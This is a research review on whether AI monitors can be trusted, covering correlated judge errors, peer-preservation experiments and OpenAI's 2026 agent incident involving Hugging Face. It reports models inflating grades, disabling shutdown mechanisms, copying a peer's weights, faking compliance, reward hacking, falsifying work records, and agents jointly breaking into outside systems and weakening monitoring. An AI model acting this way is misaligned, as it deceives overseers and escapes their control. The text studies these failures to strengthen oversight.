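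Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was still 14 to 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. The easiest group contained none of GPT-5's programs, so GPT-5 has no ratio for that group. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio was only 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty seems to explain part of its apparent bias. On a second benchmark, which tested simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the bias was much weaker and was statistically significant for only two models.

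The leniency can extend to the work of related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems. One model solved a problem and another judged whether the answer was right. The paper measured "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

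Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking those of models in their own family, and most from checking those of other families. Models that were more accurate at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A strong model is therefore a poor monitor of its own copy but can be a good monitor of a different model. The gain also fell as the two models' solutions became more similar, even when the models came from different families.

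One reason for the small gain from self-checking, unrelated to collusion, is that the newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already wrote phrases like "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, so a second check had less left to find.

### How to measure similarity

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so a useful measure of similarity has to remove that agreement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a measure for multiple-choice questions, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

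Suppose two models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options. If the models were independent and spread the rest of their probability evenly, they would agree by chance at a rate of

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1).

The first term covers cases in which both choose the right option, and the second covers cases in which both choose the same wrong one. The observed agreement is the chance that the two would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. CAPA is then

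(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65.3%, by chance. If they agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. A score of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy alone would produce, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues asked nine judges to mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflected accuracy, because better models are also more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice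 version, by 51% to 41%.

A judge may overrate the work of similar models without favouring it. Without an answer key, a judge relies on its own answers, so if it shares a wrong answer with the model it is marking, it will mark that answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that this alone is enough to inflate marks. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own, and found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. Making the judge impartial would not remove this bias, because it would still be unable to tell that the shared answer is wrong.

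### Mistakes that models share

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

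They also estimated how much various features of a pair of models added to this agreement. The last row below combines their estimates for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same basic architecture | +7.6 points | not measured |
| Both clearly more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

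A blue team can choose a monitor from another developer and with another architecture, but it can't easily avoid the factor in the last row, because it wants an accurate monitor. Choosing another developer also doesn't guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

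The problem seems to get worse as models become more capable. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using an unusual architecture might not be enough to avoid it. The tests were multiple-choice, and the models were mostly small and are now old, so the trend might not have continued.

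Shared errors appear to remain a serious problem among much stronger models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of five small open models, which were right 66% of the time on average, had a correlation of only 0.20. Among the stronger models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same one.

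*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far correlated errors reduce the number of independent votes a panel of judges provides. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. The paper tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Pairs from the same family were only slightly more correlated than other pairs (0.44 compared with 0.39). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

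Some of those items are ambiguous, and the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people. But the correlation was 0.44 on a different task with fixed answers, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, while the language models reason before they answer. All five graded essays, dialogues and other work against a rubric, a list of written criteria.

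The researchers then took each decision model's 84 most confident mistakes on the seven panels that used graded scales. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on its mistakes, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Neither more reasoning nor more expensive models from the same companies removed the effect. The researchers concluded that a judge built differently can still make the same mistakes.

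What counts as a mistake here is uncertain, because the human graders may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't mention. In that case, the models made the same mistakes because they hadn't been told the rules. The Decider's developer also used labels from an OpenAI model in its training code, so the two sides may share some training. Neither point should reassure a blue team much, because its monitors may also share instructions and training data.

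### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful outputs, and the blue team acts when either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful outputs (0.2 × 0.2) get past both, so the share caught rises from 80% with one monitor to 96% with two. If their misses have a correlation of r, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16r. The second monitor then raises the share caught by 16 × (1 − r) percentage points, so the blue team loses a fraction r of the benefit that an independent second monitor would provide.

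The table uses correlations that Hossain et al. and Kohli measured on ordinary judging tasks. The 0.07 is the average correlation between a leading model and a small open one. The rates of missed outputs are invented.

| Second monitor | Misses alone | Correlation | Safety with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80.0% |
| Copy that makes identical mistakes | 20% | 1 | 80.0% |
| Leading model from another developer | 20% | 0.56 | 87.0% |
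| Typical pair from Kohli's panel | 20% | 0.39 | 89.8% |
| Equally good and very dissimilar | 20% | 0.07 | 94.9% |
| Fully independent | 20% | 0 | 96.0% |
| Weaker but very dissimilar | 40% | 0.07 | 90.6% |

An equally good but very dissimilar monitor is probably hard to find, since capable models tend to share mistakes, so the realistic choice is between the third row and the last. With these numbers, the weaker monitor adds more even though it misses twice as many harmful outputs when used alone. It could miss up to about 58% of them and still add as much as the stronger one.

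If the blue team can run only one monitor, the stronger one catches 80% and the weaker one 60%. If the stronger one is a copy of the worker and might collude, and the weaker one would not, the weaker one is better on average only when the chance of collusion exceeds 25%. A blue team that plans for the worst case would choose the weaker one even below that threshold. Using both gives 90.6% safety if the copy is honest and 60% if it colludes, which is a good argument for adding a dissimilar monitor instead of replacing the strong one.

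Weak monitors also have to catch enough to justify the loss in usefulness. In the earlier example, the trusted model redid 20 of 1,000 outputs. If two monitors each pick 20 outputs with no overlap, the trusted model redoes 40, and usefulness falls from 89.2% to 88.4%. The drop is small, but the pair should be compared with one good monitor that picks 40 outputs, which would also catch more than it did with 20.

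How the blue team combines the ratings also matters. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. A majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly better than the six leading models alone but worse than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second dataset, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. In a majority vote, weak models can outvote a strong one that has noticed the flaw. They can't do so if a single alarm is enough to trigger an audit, but their false alarms can still waste auditors' time.

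Other results also suggest that the quality of the judges matters more than their variety. In Pombal and colleagues' experiment, a committee of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and including good judges mattered more than the number of families. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. However, the researchers could identify the best judge only because they had the right answers, which a blue team would have to get from audits.

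A cheaper arrangement is to have a fast monitor read everything and pass only the cases it is unsure about to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that this usually saved more than half of the better judge's cost, but raised accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The second monitor never sees the cases that the fast one gets confidently wrong, and would probably get them wrong too. A blue team can use this arrangement to save money on monitoring, but it is a poor way to find flaws that the first monitor misses.

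A monitor from a different developer has another advantage because models from the same family coordinate more easily, though it could still deliberately protect an unrelated model. The calculation also assumes that harmful outputs are a random mixture, but a red team, or a worker that knows both monitors well, would choose flaws that both miss. The safety figure could then be much lower than any in the table.

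The blue team can measure how often two monitors miss the same flaws. It can have the worker produce, say, 300 flawed programs, show each to both monitors in a fresh context, and count the programs whose flaws both miss. If the joint miss rate is 10%, the count will be about 30, give or take 5 by chance. This count is a better basis for choosing a pair of monitors than their developers' names or their separate accuracy scores, and auditors can study the missed programs to learn which flaws to look for themselves.

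## Experiments on models protecting other models

The judges in those experiments had no apparent stake in the grades they gave. Other researchers have tested whether a model will give another model a false grade when an honest grade would get that model shut down. This is closer to collusion, because the judge has a possible reason to protect the other model and has to deceive the people who asked for the grade to do so.

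### Grades that decide whether a model is shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models in the role of evaluator at a fictional company. The evaluator either graded another AI agent's work or managed the server that stored the agent, and doing the job faithfully would lead to that agent's shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, which the researchers call the peer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7).

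In one grading task, the evaluator summarised a year of financial data and gave a grade from A to C. The data showed steady losses, so the company's guidelines required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, the evaluator scored 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company would retire the peer if the score fell below a threshold. The researchers made sure that an honest score would be below that threshold.

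The second task came in three versions. Two used factual questions and word associations. In the third, the peer had produced "harmful" material, which the researchers simulated with harmless content associated with the colour red. This version most resembles a safety monitor's job, because an honest evaluator has to report that another model produced something forbidden.

The researchers also varied the history between the two agents. A good peer had cooperated well and had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, while neutral and bad peers had scores of 5.2 and 2.1. The evaluator read about this history either in a company file, sometimes with a reminder in its instructions, or in a summary of its own memories.

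All eight models protected the peer in some way, even when they recognised it as uncooperative. They protected cooperative peers more often, at rates of up to 99%. They inflated grades, disabled shutdown mechanisms, copied the peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, and pretended to comply when they expected people to be watching.

The highest rates are for actions such as disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for false grading. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that in an earlier version of the study with seven models, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a good peer in 99.7% of runs. Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения* puts the figure at about 15% when the model did not regard the other agent as a partner.

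For grading, the models' written reasoning is more revealing. The researchers gave the models a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, reasoning that this would lift its peer above the threshold. Failure to notice the mistakes doesn't explain this well, because a model that hadn't noticed them would have had no need for excuses.

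Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused the task openly instead, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An open refusal is inconvenient for a developer, but much safer than a false grade because the developer finds out immediately. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found a similar split among four models in a separate experiment. Some secretly or strategically overrode the shutdown, some refused on moral grounds and some complied fully.

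### What a replication confirmed

A separate team repeated the main experiments later in 2026 with five of the eight models. It ran each combination of model, scenario and peer history 50 times, and focused on the behaviours for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, models again gave more protection to peers with a better history.

The size of the effect was less certain. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. With 50 runs, a true rate of 50% can easily be measured as anything from 36% to 64%, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The larger difference may be due to a change in Gemini 3 Flash, since the original researchers also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran it with their own unchanged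 setup. If a blue team rents its monitor from another company, that model could also change without notice, and earlier test results may no longer apply.

The replication reused the original scenarios, so it shows that the result wasn't due to chance in one set of runs, but it can't show that models would behave this way in other situations.

The team also tested how model size and reasoning affected protection. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models tended to protect their peers less, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so. These results give no strong reason to expect protection to grow or disappear as models improve.

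Kimi K2.5 seems to have misbehaved knowingly, which is very different from the unintended leniency of a model reviewing its own code. In 99% of the runs in which it misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification for going ahead. A small model classified the transcripts, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain.

### Replacing the AI peer with a human employee

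To test whether these experiments show that AI systems are loyal to one another, the replication team replaced the AI peer with a human employee. The grading task and the history stayed the same, but a low score would now get the employee fired. All four models tested learned about their colleague from a memory summary.

The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, with no significant difference. They had noticed the change, since another model that read only the evaluators' reports identified the subject as a person in at least 99.8% of the human cases.

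If the models had protected the AI because it was an AI like them, they should have protected the human less. A better explanation would apply to both, such as reluctance to seriously harm a colleague or a habit of playing the loyal coworker. The original researchers don't know the cause either. According to Kahn, their possible explanations include role-playing, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve others.

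The test could have missed a modest preference for AI systems. With 50 runs on each side, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Pooling the scenarios makes the comparison more sensitive, but an average can hide differences between scenarios.

It also compared AI systems with people, so it leaves open whether models prefer related models to other AI systems. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found some evidence that they do. Their experiments put five models in situations where they could comfort another agent, give up computing time for it or otherwise look after it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards models from their own family, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other copies of Grok. Averaged over the settings, the difference between related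 and unrelated models was at most 13 percentage points. But comforting an agent is very different from hiding its sabotage, and Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has established a link between such consideration and collusion by monitors in current models.

For a blue team, it makes little difference whether a monitor gives a false grade out of special loyalty to AI systems or because it is protective of everybody. General protectiveness may even be harder to deal with, because a monitor from another developer could have it too. A protective monitor will also stay silent without a bribe, unlike the supervisor in the economic models, whom the worker has to pay.

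A protective evaluator wants its peer to survive, but may not care whether the peer's attack succeeds. It might readily report a security hole if the only result were that another model rewrote the program, whereas a copy that shared the peer's harmful aim would hide the hole even if nobody planned to shut anything down. Potter and colleagues' experiments therefore give good evidence that a model will falsify a report to protect another model, but weaker evidence that it would help with sabotage.

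### Whether the staging exaggerates the effect

The scenarios strongly encourage the evaluator to protect its peer. The peer has a trust score and is about to disappear, and a false grade can save it. A monitor that checks programs usually gets only a program and a request for a rating. Models may also recognise the situation as a test and behave differently.

Google DeepMind raised a related objection to earlier experiments, in which models used blackmail and other secret methods to avoid being shut down. Kahn reports that the company's researchers published a study in March 2026 tracing this behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. Without such language, the risk of scheming or sabotage fell to almost nothing. The researchers also found that companies almost never use such language in their own prompts.

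Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* similarly concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had resisted shutdown because it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the goal. That answers the specific criticism from March but not the broader one, because a glowing description of the peer could influence a model just as much. Confusion about priorities is a less convincing explanation in the grading tasks, because an evaluator that gives a B when the guidelines require a C isn't trying to finish its assigned job.

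etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026) describes a study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents could interfere with a partner's shutdown. Across 17 models, they did so in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. The agents had no task and were told only to explore their surroundings, so the result doesn't depend on an urgent goal. Giving them an unrelated task almost completely stopped the sabotage, which suggests that agents with a task would interfere much less often.

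Unfortunately, the sabotage increased again when the task itself triggered the shutdown. An evaluator whose low grade retires another model is in this position.

Potter and colleagues also ran the file-management scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, coding tools that programmers use for real work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the peer's weights. This makes it less likely that artificial test software caused the behaviour, but the scenario was still invented and didn't involve grading. The published rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary monitoring, where a monitor seldom knows that a single verdict will get another model deleted.

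### Hiding the consequences and other defences

The most obvious defence is not to tell the evaluator what its grade will trigger. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Context Over Content*. They asked three openly available models to judge whether answers were safe, and sometimes added one of three warnings to the instructions: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The answers stayed the same.

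The table averages the results over the three judges and two safety benchmarks. It shows how often the judges marked harmful answers as unsafe.

| What the judge knew | Subtly harmful answers | Overtly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about consequences | 38% | 81% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 34% | 79% |
| Low scores lead to removal | 35% | 81% |
| High scores lead to wide release | 35% | 80% |

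Hiding the consequences from these judges would therefore have helped only slightly. Even with no warning, they missed more than 60% of the subtly harmful answers, so most of their misses had another cause. The promise of wide release produced the largest single effect, a fall from 33.1% to 23.3% for one judge on the subtly harmful answers of one benchmark.

The pattern doesn't look much like protection from shutdown, since the threat of permanent removal had no more effect than the other warnings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that judges may avoid conflict when the stakes seem high. These judges also had no history with the model they were grading. Hiding the consequences from the evaluator might help more when it has a trusted partner to save, but they propose such blind evaluation only as future work.

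A capable monitor could also easily guess that a developer might withdraw a worker caught planting security holes. Potter and colleagues' evaluators learned about their peers from files and memories, so a blue team would have to control what the monitor can look up as well as what its instructions contain.

Removing the shared history is probably the better-supported measure. Models protected good peers more than bad ones in both the original study and the replication, and etailment reports less sabotage when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. A monitor that starts every review without memories or a trust score should be less likely to protect the worker. This won't eliminate the problem, because some models protected even bad peers, and a copy of the worker might recognise its style without any label.

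A blue team could also split the grading. If 20 separate copies each marked one answer and an ordinary program added up the marks, no copy would know whether its mark decided the outcome. A copy could then not change just enough marks to pass the threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro set out to do, though each copy could still mark generously. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

In the Stuttgart and Oxford study, instructions that explicitly banned interference reduced sabotage but didn't end it, while instructions that presented shutdown as a routine event reduced it considerably. Both changes are easy to make, and neither has much effect on usefulness. But the study measured interference with a shutdown mechanism, which a developer can also prevent by denying the monitor access to the mechanism. A developer can't prevent false grades in the same way, because a monitor has to be able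 to give grades.

Song recommends monitoring the models' reasoning. This would have exposed Kimi K2.5, which wrote down its justifications, but it may fail with other models. Gupta and colleagues searched one judge's reasoning for words connected with the warnings and found none in 4,560 judgments. A count of zero is suspiciously low, because the search terms included common words such as "consequence" and "production", which a judge might well use when discussing a dangerous answer. Even so, a blue team that reads the reasoning also needs to audit some of the grades.

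Training the behaviour away could be difficult. The replication team measured OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its later training. Its combined rate across the four kinds of misbehaviour fell only slightly, from 16.3% to 15.1%. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but pretending to comply under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. One small model is weak evidence, but a developer that tracked only the copying would have concluded that training had solved most of the problem.

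## Reported cases from AI developers

In the peer-preservation experiments, researchers invented the situation and gave the model a reason to protect another model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated against their instructions on a large scale, although nobody had set out to test for this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was meant to work alone, but about 1,200 found one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into some of its internal systems.

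Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing these events for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. An unreleased research model drove most of the attack, so most of the agents involved were copies of one model, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

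The agents wanted good scores, but many had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems about how OpenAI would score their work, and they knew that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* quotes one agent's reasoning as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined because they thought the results would help all of them and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

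Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Bribes don't explain this, which fits the economic argument that copies with a shared goal don't need them. But agents also bargained, offering their expertise in exchange for help, and recruiters pressured agents that had little left to lose. The group was far from perfectly coordinated, and some agents ignored requests to pause.

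A small minority of agents refused to take part or tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, though some may have done so only briefly. The overall share, 700 out of 1,200, is lower, probably because the 1,200 include agents whose runs had already ended.

According to Axios, only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This suggests that copies may not report one another, but nobody had given these agents that job. They also influenced each other, so their silence is much weaker evidence than the same result from 1,200 independent runs would be.

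The agents readily treated other agents as partners, but they treated the AI they thought was checking them as an obstacle. They wrongly believed that a model would read the records of their work to check for cheating, and some falsified small parts of those records. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to trick the automatic scorer, not people.

### OpenAI's explanation

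OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to four patterns.

The first is reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the developer did not intend. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training rewarded some of it.

The agents were also extremely persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents behind most of the incident had used very large amounts of reasoning, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept going.

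The third pattern, unauthorised communication, is the most relevant to collusion. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work and talk to each other, and it believes they carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Typically, one agent left a note as a memory aid, another found it, and both then realised they could communicate.

OpenAI also reports that the main model trained while agents were already using an earlier message board, so it may have learned some of the behaviour from unauthorised cooperation rather than authorised teamwork. Closing off that board would have been enough to prevent the model from learning the behaviour this way. If the behaviour came from authorised teamwork, preventing it could mean giving up some useful training. Training a similar model without any teamwork would help to show which explanation is right.

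Agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent stopped because it doubted the attack was allowed, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. A monitor that reads a worker's output could be persuaded in the same way.

The account of how training produced these patterns comes from OpenAI's own investigation, because the independent investigation didn't cover that question. The rates also can't be applied to OpenAI's products. In a later test built on the same tasks, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

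### How staff missed the early signs

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice what was happening, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents using the internet without permission | Agents kept using the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
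| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Agents had a new board running by 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The leaders handling the response in early July did not know how important the agents' communication was, although other staff had seen the board weeks earlier.

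Control experiments usually calculate safety as if somebody acts on every alarm. If staff act on only half of the correct alarms from a monitor that catches 80% of harmful outputs, safety is 40%. Testing only the monitor will miss this loss, so a blue team should also run drills in which staff receive a realistic alarm and decide whether to stop the work.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because many agents described their plans openly, but OpenAI had improved its monitors knowing what had happened.

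### From cooperating workers to a colluding monitor

The July incident shows that copies of a model can cooperate against instructions for days. No AI monitor was reading the agents' work at the time, so it was not a case of a monitor covering for a worker. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during routine coding work and that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Neither that report nor the accounts of the July incident describe a monitor that knowingly passed harmful work.

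The July agents also communicated constantly, so their success is weak evidence about whether a worker and a monitor could arrive at the same plan without communicating. Their success does weaken the argument that developers can prevent collusion by restricting what models say to each other. Anthropic's version of that argument relied on employees or automatic monitors reading the available channels. OpenAI's agents used a channel nobody had meant to provide, and the people who noticed it did not stop them.

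Isolation is still worth having. Two agents are fully isolated only if nothing that one can change is visible to the other, which is hard to achieve when thousands of agents share computer systems. A worker can't be fully isolated from its monitor, because the monitor has to read the worker's output. But a blue team can make the connection one-way by sending the monitor's verdict only to people or to a simple program, and by starting each review without memories. The worker can then still address the monitor, but the two can't negotiate. Isolating workers from each other has a bigger drawback, because developers also want agents that can divide up a large job.

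The investigation shows how hard it can be to tell collusion from error. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search for falsified records, and it missed several cases. They think this was mainly because the falsification was complex and hard to follow. Nothing suggests that the model was protecting its copies, but a colluding model could have missed the same cases. Having people or another developer's model read a sample would have helped to rule out collusion.

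### Cases that nobody hears about

The public learns of an incident only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it. Both were unusually likely for the July attack because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own agents' role. When a monitor gives a bad program a good rating, there may be no outside victim to report it, and the program may not do visible damage for months.

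Suppose there were ten conspicuous incidents and ten quiet ones, and that each conspicuous incident had a 50% chance of becoming public and each quiet one a 5% chance. The public record would then contain about five conspicuous incidents and most likely no quiet ones. The lack of a known case of monitor collusion is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

The number of known cases also depends on how hard companies look and how much they choose to disclose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the July incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The count is an allegation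 in a lawsuit, but it suggests that the best-known case may be a small part of the total.

### Tighter isolation and more monitoring at OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI separated its agents more strictly from one another and from the internet. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in testing. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

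OpenAI's most direct response to the missed signs is a new rule for its most severe alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff investigated a real alert and let the test continue. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, since OpenAI's highest-level alerts have so far been false outside deliberate tests, but a short pause does little harm compared with a break-in at another company. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

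These changes make OpenAI more dependent on AI monitors. They would probably have stopped the July attack, when no monitor was running, but they offer less protection if the monitor itself can't be trusted.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also invited outsiders to check their work. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The six work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

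In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the AI research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the terms were much narrower. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

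Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and thezvi quotes the main ones in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; it must be told before substantive talks with others |
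| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor may say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then know that something was missing without knowing what it was.

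METR has stronger terms at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but they are not typical of Anthropic's assessors. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). At OpenAI, METR has a narrower assignment than it had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

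Narrow redactions can still hide a lot. In November, METR published a separate analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its models. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, but that redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates. METR was evidently willing to contradict a company that gives it access, but outsiders can't fully check its reasoning.

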